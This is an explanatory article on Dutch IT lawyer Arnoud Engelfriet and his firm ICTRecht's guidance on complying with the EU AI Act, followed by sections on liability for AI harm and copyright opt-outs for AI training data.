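# Arnoud Engelfriet on AI law and compliance with the EU AI Act

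## Who is Arnoud Engelfriet, and what has he written and taught about AI law?

Arnoud Engelfriet (born 1974) is a Dutch computer scientist, IT lawyer and patent attorney who writes and teaches about AI law. He is a partner and Chief Knowledge Officer at ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam, and has posted every working day since 2007 on his technology law blog, Ius Mentis. His recent books and courses are mainly about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on AI systems and models.

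The Act has given Dutch organisations a practical reason to look for someone like Engelfriet, who can explain both machine-learning models and the statute. The Act applies to organisations that use AI as well as to those that build it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), one of the first duties to take effect, on 2 February 2025, required organisations that used or offered AI to make sure their staff knew enough to work with it responsibly, taking into account each person's experience and training. That job tends to fall to lawyers, privacy officers and risk managers, who may never have had to ask how a machine-learning model works.

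### From Philips to ICTRecht

According to his ICTRecht staff profile, *Arnoud Engelfriet*, he has worked on the border between computing and law since 1993, when he was still in his teens. He spent ten years as IP Counsel at Royal Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and qualified as a Dutch and European patent attorney through that work. The biography accompanying the American edition of his textbook, *AI and Algorithms*, lists him with the titles "Mr.ir.", which in the Netherlands denote degrees in law and engineering.

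In August 2008 the blogger Branko Collin announced that Engelfriet's first book, *De wet op internet* ("The Law on Internet"), would appear that September. Collin (2008), who disclosed that he had been guest-posting on Ius Mentis, called Engelfriet "a geek turning lawyer" and thought his knowledge of the technology put him ahead of other lawyers in the field. By October 2009 Engelfriet was an associate at ICTRecht. *Legal aspects of the Open Web* (Engelfriet, 2009), a conference talk he gave to web developers that month, covered copyright, database rights, user licences and whether privacy law could hamper social networks.

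He has since become a partner and runs the firm's training arm, the ICTRecht Academy. He also lectures part-time at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and co-founded JuriBlox, a legal software company. The Next Web's *All Articles By Arnoud Engelfriet* adds that he built NDA Lynn, an AI program that reads non-disclosure agreements, so he has built AI for legal work as well as advised on it.

### Ius Mentis

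Ius Mentis is a reference site with a blog. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, in its catalogue entry *ius mentis*, describes the site as Dutch-language guidance for lawyers and ICT professionals, with "crash course" sections that introduce basic definitions alongside the law. A blog post usually starts with a news item or a reader's question and gives a legal answer in a few paragraphs.

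Engelfriet used this form from the start. One of his oldest posts, on the same archive page as *Alweer eerste rechtszaak over GPL* ("Yet another first court case about the GPL", an open-source licence), is about modchips, which people solder into game consoles to change what the consoles will play. He writes that you may in principle alter a device you have bought, though you will often lose the warranty. But getting round copy protection or region locks is illegal, and distributing modchips for that purpose is a crime. The post ends with a link to a longer article on the reference site and the signature "Arnoud".

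24oranges (2011), an English-language blog about the Netherlands, retold another story, about a firm that claimed a trade mark on the hashtag #weetjevandedag (roughly, "fact of the day"). Engelfriet made three points against the claim. First, the registration covered an image, a square cartoon smiley, so anyone who left out the image did not infringe. Second, the phrase was too general to distinguish one product from another. Third, the owners said they had already won a court case over the mark, but there was no trace of that case.

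IALS lists the site under subjects ranging from patents and trade marks to software and e-commerce, but not under AI. Engelfriet's ICTRecht profile now lists AI first among his specialisms, ahead of data and software.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, a structure that Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), two Dutch professors of public law, describe as a pyramid. Banned practices, such as social scoring, manipulative techniques and emotion recognition at work, are at the top. High-risk systems, which the Act permits under strict duties, come next. ICTRecht, in a cheat sheet for clients, sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, or a safety part of one (Annex I of the Act). It can also serve a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, recruitment,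 public benefits, policing and the courts. A system on that list may still not count as high-risk, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a human. Some lower-risk systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. Most other AI systems face few duties or none. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter.

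An organisation's duties also depend on its role. A company that develops a recruitment tool and sells it under its own name is the provider and has most of the duties. An employer that uses the tool to screen applicants is a deployer and has fewer. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *GenAI compliance FAQ* (2026) also begins with these roles and the test for high risk. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models and on fines followed on 2 August 2025, as the lawyer Roeland de Bruin sets out in *Introduction AI-Act*. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), an amendment that moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028,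 so De Bruin's dates for high-risk systems are out of date.

### The books on AI

Engelfriet's American publisher credits him with over a dozen books on IT and law. The bookseller Wristers lists his Dutch books *Van artificial intelligence tot zoekfunctie* ("From artificial intelligence to search function") and *De AI Act*. He also wrote the Dutch textbook *AI & Algoritmen: wet en ethiek in de praktijk* ("AI & Algorithms: law and ethics in practice") and its English counterpart, *AI and Algorithms: Mastering Legal and Ethical Compliance*.

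The first English edition of *AI and algorithms* came out on 2 January 2024, before the text of the EU AI Act was final. EU negotiators had reached their political deal only in December 2023, and, as Meuwese and Wolswinkel recount, many rounds of votes and linguistic corrections followed before the official text appeared on 12 July 2024. A book that explained the Act article by article would have been out of date within months. Engelfriet (2024) instead used the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI as a framework. These non-binding guidelines, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed, name seven requirements that an AI system should meet.

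After two chapters on the history of AI and on the Act, the book follows the expert group's guidelines in order, with one chapter for each requirement. Chapter 3 covers human agency and oversight, chapter 4 technical robustness and safety, chapter 5 privacy and data governance, chapter 6 transparency, chapter 7 diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, chapter 8 societal and environmental well-being, and chapter 9 accountability. Chapter 10 covers ALTAI, the group's checklist for using the guidelines in self-assessment. The book therefore covers more than the law requires. Chapter 8, for instance, discusses carbon footprints and social impact assessments, and has no counterpart in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

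The American edition, from Technics Publications, followed in May 2024 with the same ten-chapter structure. The revised 2025/26 edition appeared on 21 October 2025, more than a year after the Act became final. The summary at Wristers emphasises procedure, covering how to classify a system as high-risk, what follows from using a general-purpose model, and which route leads to a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. The revision offers flowcharts, quality-management checklists and plans for monitoring a system after sale. It also connects the Act to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and to the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST. It still covers ethics, now as a way to "go beyond mere compliance".

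The authorship also changed. Wristers names Engelfriet as the sole author of the first edition of *AI and algorithms* (2024), as do ICTRecht and the American publisher for their editions. For the current, revised edition, the bookseller names both Engelfriet and Machiel Takens, a legal counsel who taught with him at ICTRecht. The views in it therefore belong to both men, rather than to Engelfriet alone as in the 2024 editions.

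Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act* (2024) is a separate, article-by-article book. ICTRecht took advance orders for it before the official text of the Act was out, with publication planned for July 2024. The current edition, dated 1 October 2025, has 450 pages and covers all 113 articles and the annexes. Wristers recommends it to judges and academics as well as practising lawyers, and mentions 168 literature references and a discussion of open issues. The table of contents of Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act Edition 2025/26* suggests where he found the difficulties. The definitions in Article 3 take up nearly forty pages, by far the most of any article, while Article 4, on AI literacy, gets three.

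Both current editions went to press before the Digital Omnibus, so the 2025 commentary on Article 113 lists the old start dates for the high-risk duties.

### The CAICO course

CAICO stands for Certified AI Compliance Officer. ICTRecht credits Engelfriet with initiating the course. Its brochure for the edition that began in January 2024, *Opleiding tot AI Compliance Officer* (2023), lists him first among the main lecturers. Participants in that edition did exercises on the AI Act and a proposed AI Liability Directive when neither was yet law.

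The course assumes no prior knowledge and is open to anyone working at college or university level who regularly deals with AI, including lawyers, notaries, data protection officers, auditors, developers and project managers. ICTRecht's *Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO®) Course* describes the current format as about eight hours of e-learning followed by three days of work on realistic cases. On the first day, participants work out whether a system legally counts as AI, which risk class it falls into and what kind of human oversight suits it. The second day covers robustness and accountability, and participants fill in a "use case card" and a risk control matrix and draft parts of an AI policy. On the third day, they deal with personal data, intellectual property and training data, and practise a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires of some deployers of high-risk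 systems. The three days regroup the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines, so the course and the textbook have the same basic structure. ICTRecht says Engelfriet wrote his book for the programme.

The exam is an online multiple-choice test on the whole textbook and the e-learning. Candidates may consult any source they like except AI tools. (The Dutch brochure, ICTRecht's *Opleiding tot Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO®)*, meanwhile offers them three months of ChatGPT, with the firm's own custom versions, for use during the course.)

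CCLTE, a foundation that ICTRecht calls independent, handles certification. According to ICTRecht's *About the course*, the foundation developed the content and learning objectives with experts from the field. Those who pass may use the title at once, and from the second year they must earn continuing education points by taking courses, attending conferences, publishing or teaching. Since 1 May 2026 they have also had to register actively with CCLTE to keep the title. The qualification is private. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, but the AI Act creates no comparable post.

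Organisations have taken up the CAICO training all the same. ICTRecht says it has trained over 1,400 people and received an average rating of 8 out of 10 in 2025. There is also some outside evidence of uptake, as Utrecht University's AI policy page, *AI Compliance*, has a section on the CAICOs in the university's faculties.

A place costs €3,700 before tax, a quarter more than the €2,950 charged in January 2024. Even at the older price, 1,400 places would come to about €4 million, though group discounts and in-house editions make the actual revenue hard to know. ICTRecht also sells training, reading and legal advice for before and after the course, and publishes the textbook under its own imprint. Its price list includes a one-day AI Act training for €975, worth seven education points, and a package of webinars and reading for €575, worth fourteen. *Volledige AI beheersing*, an ICTRecht white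 paper, promotes a second certificate, for people who introduce AI systems. Participants in the 2024 edition got 10% off their next quote for ICTRecht's legal advice, up to €500.

So Engelfriet earns part of his living from the law he comments on. This matters little for his reading of a particular article, which anyone can check against the text, but more when he or his firm judges how much expertise an organisation needs. A complicated Act with a near deadline helps sell courses, while postponing the high-risk duties reduces demand for them, at least for a while.

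## How does he advise organisations to comply with the AI Act, and does he think it workable?

Engelfriet's firm, ICTRecht, advises organisations to list the algorithms they use, work out which are AI systems, establish their own role, check for banned practices and classify the risk before turning to their duties under the AI Act. The firm considers the Act workable but thinks organisations badly needed the extra time that the Digital Omnibus gave them in July 2026. The firm's guidance is unsigned, so Engelfriet may not share all of these positions.

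Take an employer that wants to buy a tool to rank job applicants.

### The inventory and the definition of AI

ICTRecht's *AI in your organisation* advises employers to start before they buy a tool, by working out what problem it will solve, how it works, what data will go into it and which colleagues to involve. They should also ask what data the supplier used to train it. ICTRecht gives the example of a vegetable grower whose new inspection system rejects every tomato because its makers trained it only on potatoes. A tool for ranking job applicants that was trained on one company's past hires could fail in a similar way at another company.

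The Dutch Interior Ministry's guide *AI verordening Handreiking AI systemen* (2025) follows the same order. Organisations first add to their existing inventories of algorithms in general, then pick out the AI systems.

ICTRecht's *De AI Act*, an undated factsheet from before the Omnibus, distinguishes AI from ordinary algorithms by whether the software derives its own rules. A program that runs on if-then rules written by people falls outside the Act. A CV-ranking tool is an ordinary algorithm if it gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience because a recruiter chose those numbers, but it is AI if it learned from old applications which CVs tend to lead to a job offer.

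That simplifies Article 3(1). The full definition covers a machine-based system with some autonomy that may adapt after deployment and that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations. Most of the difficulty is in the word "infers". *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) argues that it remains vague when applied to real examples.

A Dutch dispute about OxRec is a good test of ICTRecht's position. The probation service uses this software when advising judges, to estimate a person's risk of reoffending from facts such as age, sex and previous convictions. On 12 February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec was a high-risk AI system. It also concluded that three instruments for assessing male sex offenders (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) were not AI systems, because people had devised their scoring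 rules.

OxRec's developers used Cox proportional hazards regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating patients' chances of survival. They applied it to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners, including whether and when each had reoffended, to calculate how heavily each factor should count. The inspectorate called this supervised machine learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this classification convincing at first sight but see room for doubt. In a Cox model, people decide in advance which factors to include and how they relate to each other, and only the weights come from the data. A neural network can also learn from the data that, say, young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group.

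Whether OxRec derives its own rules depends on what counts as a rule. OxRec is AI if its weights are rules, but not if the rules are the structure of the model, which people wrote. Complexity doesn't settle the matter, as Bijlsma and colleagues point out, because computer scientists apply the term machine learning even to naive Bayes, a spam-filter method about as simple as a Cox model. It also doesn't matter that OxRec stopped learning before anyone used it, because the definition allows a system to adapt after deployment but doesn't require it, and most machine-learning systems in use don't adapt.

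The European Commission's guidelines lean towards the wide reading, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Bijlsma and colleagues see problems with both readings. The wide one could turn the AI Act into a statistics act that covers many everyday methods in education, finance and medicine. The narrow one would exclude software that can affect a person's liberty, even though Annex III expressly lists that field as high-risk. They also doubt that the inspectorate was right about the other three instruments, since the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for things like database filters.

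ICTRecht's distinction works for the two versions of the ranking tool above but fails for a third, in which people choose the factors and a regression sets the points. An employer using that version is in the same position as the probation service, and it would be prudent to treat the tool as AI until the Court rules.

### Role and banned practices

The employer remains a deployer as long as it uses the tool as delivered. Under Article 25, a buyer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, ICTRecht says that an HR department that writes an extensive set of prompts and adds data to make ChatGPT screen CVs may become the provider of a new high-risk system. The department would then have to arrange the conformity assessment itself.

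In its advice on older systems, ICTRecht wrongly writes that the Act has no formal definition of a substantial modification, and suggests asking whether the market would see a version 2.0 or merely a 2.3. Article 3(23) of the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2024), defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. The version number is therefore a poor guide, because a small update can meet that test and a large planned one can fail it.

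The employer then checks the prohibitions in Article 5. ICTRecht mentions social scoring by governments, but the ban in the Act's final text covers companies too. A tool that marked applicants down for their behaviour in an unrelated part of life could fall under that ban. A video-interview feature that infers emotions could also be prohibited, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

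The firm's factsheet describes the bans as absolute, with no weighing of interests and no role for consent. The Omnibus has since made the part about consent out of date. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) explains that the amendment added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that can generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers AI that can generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's freely given, specific and informed consent. ICTRecht traces both bans to the controversy in late 2025 over Grok, a chatbot that made such images easy to produce.

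### Why the ranking tool is high-risk

ICTRecht tells organisations to read Annex III literally. A system counts as high-risk only if it matches one of the specific uses described there, and operating in a sensitive sector is not enough. AI for the cybersecurity of railways, for instance, is not on the list, even though railways are critical infrastructure. The ranking tool clearly matches, because point 4 of the Annex covers AI for recruiting and selecting people, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

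Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work. The provider has to write down its reasons beforehand. A supplier might well argue that ranking is preparatory, since a recruiter still decides whom to invite.

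The argument fails because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, including performance at work. ICTRecht concludes that sorting application letters by the relevance of the CV is profiling, whoever makes the decision afterwards. That seems right, since a relevance score predicts how well the applicant would do the job. Law & More's *High-risk AI systems* confirms that the Omnibus kept this rule. The exemption would be much more likely to cover a tool that only converted CVs into one format.

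The firm calls this procedure unambiguous and says organisations needn't work out for themselves whether a risk is "high". This is true of the ranking tool, but less so of a listed system that doesn't profile, because someone then has to judge whether its risk is "significant". The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification only on 19 May 2026. Wijnant (2026) writes in *AI Act alert* that they add clarity but may also bring more systems into the high-risk category.

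### What the employer must do

ICTRecht summarises the deployer's job as having properly trained people oversee the system's operation and monitor it for incidents. Under Article 26, the employer must follow the supplier's instructions, give oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and ensure that its input data are relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and stop using the tool if it presents a risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and inform workers' representatives and affected staff before using the tool at work. Jovović, Gelmers and Hofman (2025), in *Ook in het arbeidsrecht krijgen we met de AI-verordening te maken*, stress that employees and their representatives gain new rights, and that fines can reach 3% of turnover.

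These duties will apply from 2 December 2027. Guidance from before July 2026, including the firm's own factsheet, still has August 2026.

The firm writes that human oversight often fails in practice when a person has to check every output, because people lose concentration and start to follow the machine. It prefers to have the system call in a human when it exceeds set limits or meets an unusual case. I expect this would suit a factory better than a recruitment department.

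In recruitment, the mistake that matters most is ranking a good applicant near the bottom of the list, and nothing about such a case would cause the software to flag it as unusual.

Some employers must also do a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the tool. ICTRecht compares this with the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which any organisation may have to do when its use of personal data is risky. The fundamental rights assessment is mainly for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary company that ranks applicants therefore does only the data protection assessment, while a municipality with the same tool does both. The municipality can combine them in one document, and ICTRecht points to two free government templates, the IAMA and the AIIA. The firm adds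 that the fundamental rights assessment must cover risks to society and the environment. Article 27 doesn't list these separately. It covers harm to the people and groups the system is likely to affect, human oversight, and what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how it handles complaints.

The employer may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health to find out whether the tool discriminates, but the GDPR protects such data strictly. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use it for detecting bias. The Omnibus adds Article 4a, which extends this to deployers, and to other AI systems and models where strictly necessary. Privacy experts have criticised the change, and ICTRecht finds this understandable, because people who gave their data for one purpose may see it used for another without being asked again. But ICTRecht also sees the benefit of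 better tests for discrimination, and calls this a balancing act.

### AI literacy and transparency

Other duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. In *AI literacy*, ICTRecht told organisations to ensure that employees and board members understood what AI is, how it works and which legal and ethical questions it raises. The firm recommended training, an AI policy, outside experts, cooperation between departments and regular evaluation.

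The Omnibus has softened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support and develop AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. ICTRecht infers that supervisors cannot demand a specific course, and expects enforcement to become considerably harder. This conclusion is more credible because it goes against the firm's interest in selling AI courses. However, ICTRecht slightly exaggerates the change by describing the old duty as one of result, since the original Article 4 only required organisations to act "to their best extent".

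The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. ICTRecht wrote that it regularly saw people on LinkedIn who mistakenly thought "everything" had been postponed.

A chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, unless that is obvious, and providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Providers of generative systems got a short extension on the marking requirement, until 2 December 2026.

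The mark can be invisible, and ICTRecht mentions the Content Credentials codes that LinkedIn and Instagram detect to show a logo. A deepfake needs a visible label. For text, the firm says that whether it needs a label depends on whether it informs the public, as news does, and whether a human has reviewed it. An e-mail or a novel needs no label, and neither does a news article that an editor has checked. For the news article to be exempt, the Act also requires a person or organisation to hold editorial responsibility for it, which the factsheet omits.

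### General-purpose and open-source models

ICTRecht uses ChatGPT as an example to explain why general-purpose AI models have separate rules. ChatGPT can assess a CV, but that alone doesn't make it a recruitment system. Such models have no specific purpose, so a test based on intended use doesn't fit them. Their providers instead mainly have to document how the models work, their limits and their training data, so that others can build compliant systems on them. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, such as one that makes it easy to develop chemical weapons. The firm writes that legislators couldn't work out how to measure such a risk and settled for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

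The factsheet overstates the exemption for open source. It describes openly licensed systems and models as exempt in principle, except for prohibited practices and high-risk uses. ICTRecht's own cheat sheet, *AI Act*, calls the exception "very limited", which is closer to the law. Open-source chatbots and deepfake generators still fall under the transparency rules, and providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

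### Supervision

According to ICTRecht, the Dutch plan is for existing authorities to supervise the organisations they already know. For example, the health inspectorate would supervise medical AI, and the financial markets authority would supervise AI in finance. The data protection authority would cover the rest. The Act required member states to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Netherlands had still not done so when ICTRecht wrote about the Omnibus almost a year later.

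The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. An HR department that turned ChatGPT into a CV screener would probably still answer to a Dutch authority, because it would be the provider of the system but not of the model. ICTRecht doubts that the AI Office will have much control over Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

ICTRecht's *Discover everything about the AI Act. Download our Cheat Sheet* gives the maximum fine for misleading a supervisor as €7.5 million or 1.5% of worldwide turnover, but the percentage in Article 99 is 1%.

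### The Omnibus and the case against delay

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that member states were late in designating authorities and that the harmonised standards and compliance tools for high-risk systems were also late. The standards matter because they turn the Act's general requirements into something a provider can test. The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of such tools, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

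ICTRecht calls the extra time "sorely needed", since the standards and guidance are still unfinished. It doesn't consider the Omnibus a fundamental revision, because the high-risk duties hardly changed. It also wonders how much smaller companies will gain from simpler documentation and lower fines when the heaviest obligations remain. The firm's complaint is mostly about timing, and it advises organisations to use the extra months to prepare.

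Industry wanted more than a later start, which does little for those who find the burden itself too heavy. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued for dealing with the deadline first, so that legislators could then examine without time pressure whether the Act works in practice and where it needs to improve.

The more serious objection comes from those who oppose the delay. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat when the Commission presented its plan. A committee of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) asked for advice on how the delay would affect legal certainty and the protection of fundamental rights. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explained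 how a temporary delay could have permanent effects. The high-risk rules are not retroactive, so a later start lets more systems onto the market before the rules apply.

ICTRecht understates this problem. It writes that high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026 have until December 2030 to comply, but under Article 111 that deadline applies only to components of certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and border control. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Other existing systems have no final date and come under the high-risk duties only when their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an old ranking tool for years without significant design changes.

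The lack of standards is a good reason to give providers more time, but not to keep tools sold in the meantime exempt indefinitely. Legislators could have postponed the duties and still set a deadline for private users, as they did for public authorities.

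## Who does he hold responsible for harm by AI, and what may AI take from others?

The AI Act aims to prevent harm, but it has no rules on compensation. An applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly puts at the bottom of the list has to rely on ordinary liability law.

The view on liability below is that of Tycho de Graaf, professor of technology and private law at Leiden, who wants both the organisations that use AI and those that make it to pay for harm. Engelfriet's own signed argument is about harm to authors whose work AI companies copy to train their models.

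### Liability for damage

The Netherlands has no separate statute on AI liability. According to Law & More's *AI liability in the Netherlands*, victims have to use the ordinary rules on contract, tort and product liability.

If the ranking tool doesn't do what the supplier promised, the employer can claim for breach of contract under Article 6:74 of the Dutch Civil Code. The applicant usually has no contract with either of them, so she must claim in tort under Article 6:162. She must show that the employer or the supplier acted unlawfully and was at fault, and that this caused her loss. Causation is hard to prove, because someone else might have got the job even if her score had been right.

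Product liability requires a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that come onto the market after that date, and it expressly counts software as a product.

*Buitencontractuele aansprakelijkheid van producenten van AI-systemen* (de Graaf, 2023) examines the Commission's proposal for this directive, among other texts. Under the 1985 rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. De Graaf thinks it only logical to change this for software, since the producer can still update it. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist because its maker never issued a necessary safety update. The maker can then be liable even if the car was safe when it left the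 factory. The new rules also let a court order the maker to disclose documents. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

None of this helps the applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a missed salary or discrimination as such.

The AI Liability Directive, a planned law that the Commission has since withdrawn, would have been more relevant to her. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022, the same day as the new product liability rules, according to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. It would have left national tort law in place and made some things easier to prove. If a defendant had breached a duty of care and this had plausibly influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed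 that the breach caused the output. But the presumption would have applied only to systems that act by themselves. If the software merely advised and a person decided, the victim would still have had to prove the link, so the presumption would probably not have helped an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing the ranking. De Graaf passes on another scholar's warning that this limit might tempt producers to have a human rubber-stamp the machine's decisions.

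The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025) reports.

De Graaf mainly criticised the proposals for giving so little attention to professional users. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for a regulation that would make both users and producers liable, and for high-risk systems this liability would apply regardless of fault. De Graaf finds such a rule for users easy to defend. A company that uses AI profits from it, is easy to find, and can insure itself or pass the claim on to its supplier. The counterargument is that the producer can prevent damage most cheaply and is often the only one able to repair the software. De Graaf agrees that this is a reason for the producer to bear the loss in the end, but not for sending the victim to the producer first. After all, EU law already makes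 shops responsible for software updates that only the manufacturer can write.

I find this convincing for the ranking tool, because the applicant knows which company rejected her but may never find out who made the software.

De Graaf wanted to merge the two liability directives and add a claim against professional users. One of the directives was withdrawn, so victims depend on national law for such claims. Dutch law makes users strictly liable for some defective things, but the Civil Code defines a "thing" as a physical object. The user of a faulty robot may therefore be liable without fault, while the user of the same software in the cloud is not, unless lawyers find what de Graaf calls creative solutions.

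### Chatbots and contract clauses

A business can also be bound by a contract that its AI made by mistake. ICTRecht's *Is an agreement with an AI agent legally binding?* describes a fictional gym whose AI agent sells 2,000 people unlimited access, physiotherapy and free protein shakes for €8 a month. Under Article 3:35 of the Civil Code, the gym has to honour the deal if the customers could reasonably believe that it meant the offer, though the low price gave them some reason to doubt it. More ordinary mistakes are riskier for a business. ICTRecht's *Responsible use of AI chatbot for customer service* mentions chatbots that misinform customers about return policies, and few customers would question a return period that was a few weeks too long.

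Buyers of AI can cover some risks in the purchase contract. De Graaf and his colleague Gitta Veldt advised users to cover in particular the risk of becoming the producer themselves. A user might become one by training a self-learning system badly, and usually has neither the source code nor the expertise to carry out a producer's duties. A useful clause would oblige the supplier to provide information and help. De Graaf also points to the model terms that the city of Amsterdam uses when it buys algorithms. These require that it be possible to explain why the algorithm reached a particular decision and which factors mattered most, which went further than the transparency rule in the Commission's draft of the AI Act. An employer with such a clause could at least tell the applicant why she was ranked at the bottom.

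### Copying work to train a model

Engelfriet wrote the article *Werkt de mijnwerk opt-out voor mijn werk?* ("Does the mining opt-out work for my work?", 2024) with Dirk Visser, a practising lawyer and professor of intellectual property at Leiden. They put ChatGPT's training data at about a petabyte, roughly the text of a billion books. The easiest way to get that much text is to download everything on the internet.

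Suppose a crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies a newspaper article for this purpose. Copying normally requires the rightholder's permission, and the Dutch government has told the Tweede Kamer that this also applies to text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find things like patterns and trends. Without permission, the crawler's owner needs an exception. Dutch law has two, both from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 15n of the Copyright Act is for scientific research. Anyone, including a company, can use Article 15o if they have lawful access to the work and the rightholder has not expressly reserved the right in an appropriate way, "such as" by machine-readable means if the work is online. The crawler's owner may then copy the newspaper article without asking or paying.

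Engelfriet and Visser are not sure that copyright should cover text and data mining, because mining extracts facts and statistical patterns from a work and nobody reads or looks at the copies. But EU law defines copying very broadly, and they note that the debate has largely moved on to the exceptions. Visser soon considered the matter settled for training. In *AI (Act) en auteursrecht* (2024), he points out that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs from text and data mining, which would make little sense if training were not a form of it.

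An older exception, for temporary copies, is less useful to AI developers because they want to keep their data to retrain their models. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the exception to a company that scanned articles, picked out words automatically and then deleted the scans.

Rightholders also object on the basis of the three-step test, which allows an exception only in special cases, and only if it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harms the rightholder's legitimate interests. Publishers argue that free training does both, because they could have sold the data and the resulting AI competes with them. Engelfriet and Visser think this goes rather far, because an exception fails the test only if it cuts off a real source of income, not merely the possibility of charging for something. But their answer gets weaker as AI companies start to pay for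 data, and Engelfriet and Visser themselves note that the big companies can afford licences.

Lawful access is also sometimes hard to establish. An article that a newspaper puts online for everyone clearly qualifies, but a miner often can't tell whether a copy of a paywalled article on someone else's site does. Engelfriet and Visser suggest a comparison with the Court's GS Media ruling, which presumes that commercial parties know when they are linking to illegal material. By analogy, a company that mines would have to prove that its sources were lawful. Engelfriet and Visser leave open whether a subscription contract can forbid mining, since they see good arguments on both sides.

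### An opt-out that machines can't read

Most of the article is about the second condition. Mining is fully automatic, so a crawler has to be able to recognise an opt-out without human help. Engelfriet and Visser explain that the obvious tool, robots.txt, is poorly suited to this. It is a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should leave alone. A publisher can use it to exclude crawlers by name, but this misses any crawler the publisher hasn't heard of yet. If the publisher excludes all crawlers, its site also disappears from Google.

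Some newspapers, including *Le Monde* and *The Guardian*, tried to get round this by writing a reservation into the file in ordinary language, on a line beginning with "#", which tells a computer to skip that line. Engelfriet and Visser doubt that such a reservation would hold up in court. In their view, a text is machine-readable when people have agreed beforehand what each symbol means. They consider the argument that language models can now read ordinary sentences, but think relying on the models would be too error-prone because websites word their bans in so many different ways.

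A label attached to a work can also be lost when the work is copied. The art site DeviantArt lets users tag a picture "NoImageAI", but the tag isn't included when someone downloads the picture, so a copy posted elsewhere looks free to use. Publishers have also proposed new protocols. One of them, the TDM Reservation Protocol, had some support among European publishers by September 2023, but no company that mines data had joined the discussion or shown interest in supporting it.

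If an opt-out counts only when it follows an accepted standard, AI companies can defeat it by accepting none. Engelfriet and Visser find it hard to believe that legislators meant to let companies keep themselves "blind" in this way. They argue that if the law gives authors an opt-out, that opt-out has to work in practice, whatever AI companies are willing to do. They wanted a standard quickly, and wanted the Commission to set one if the market didn't.

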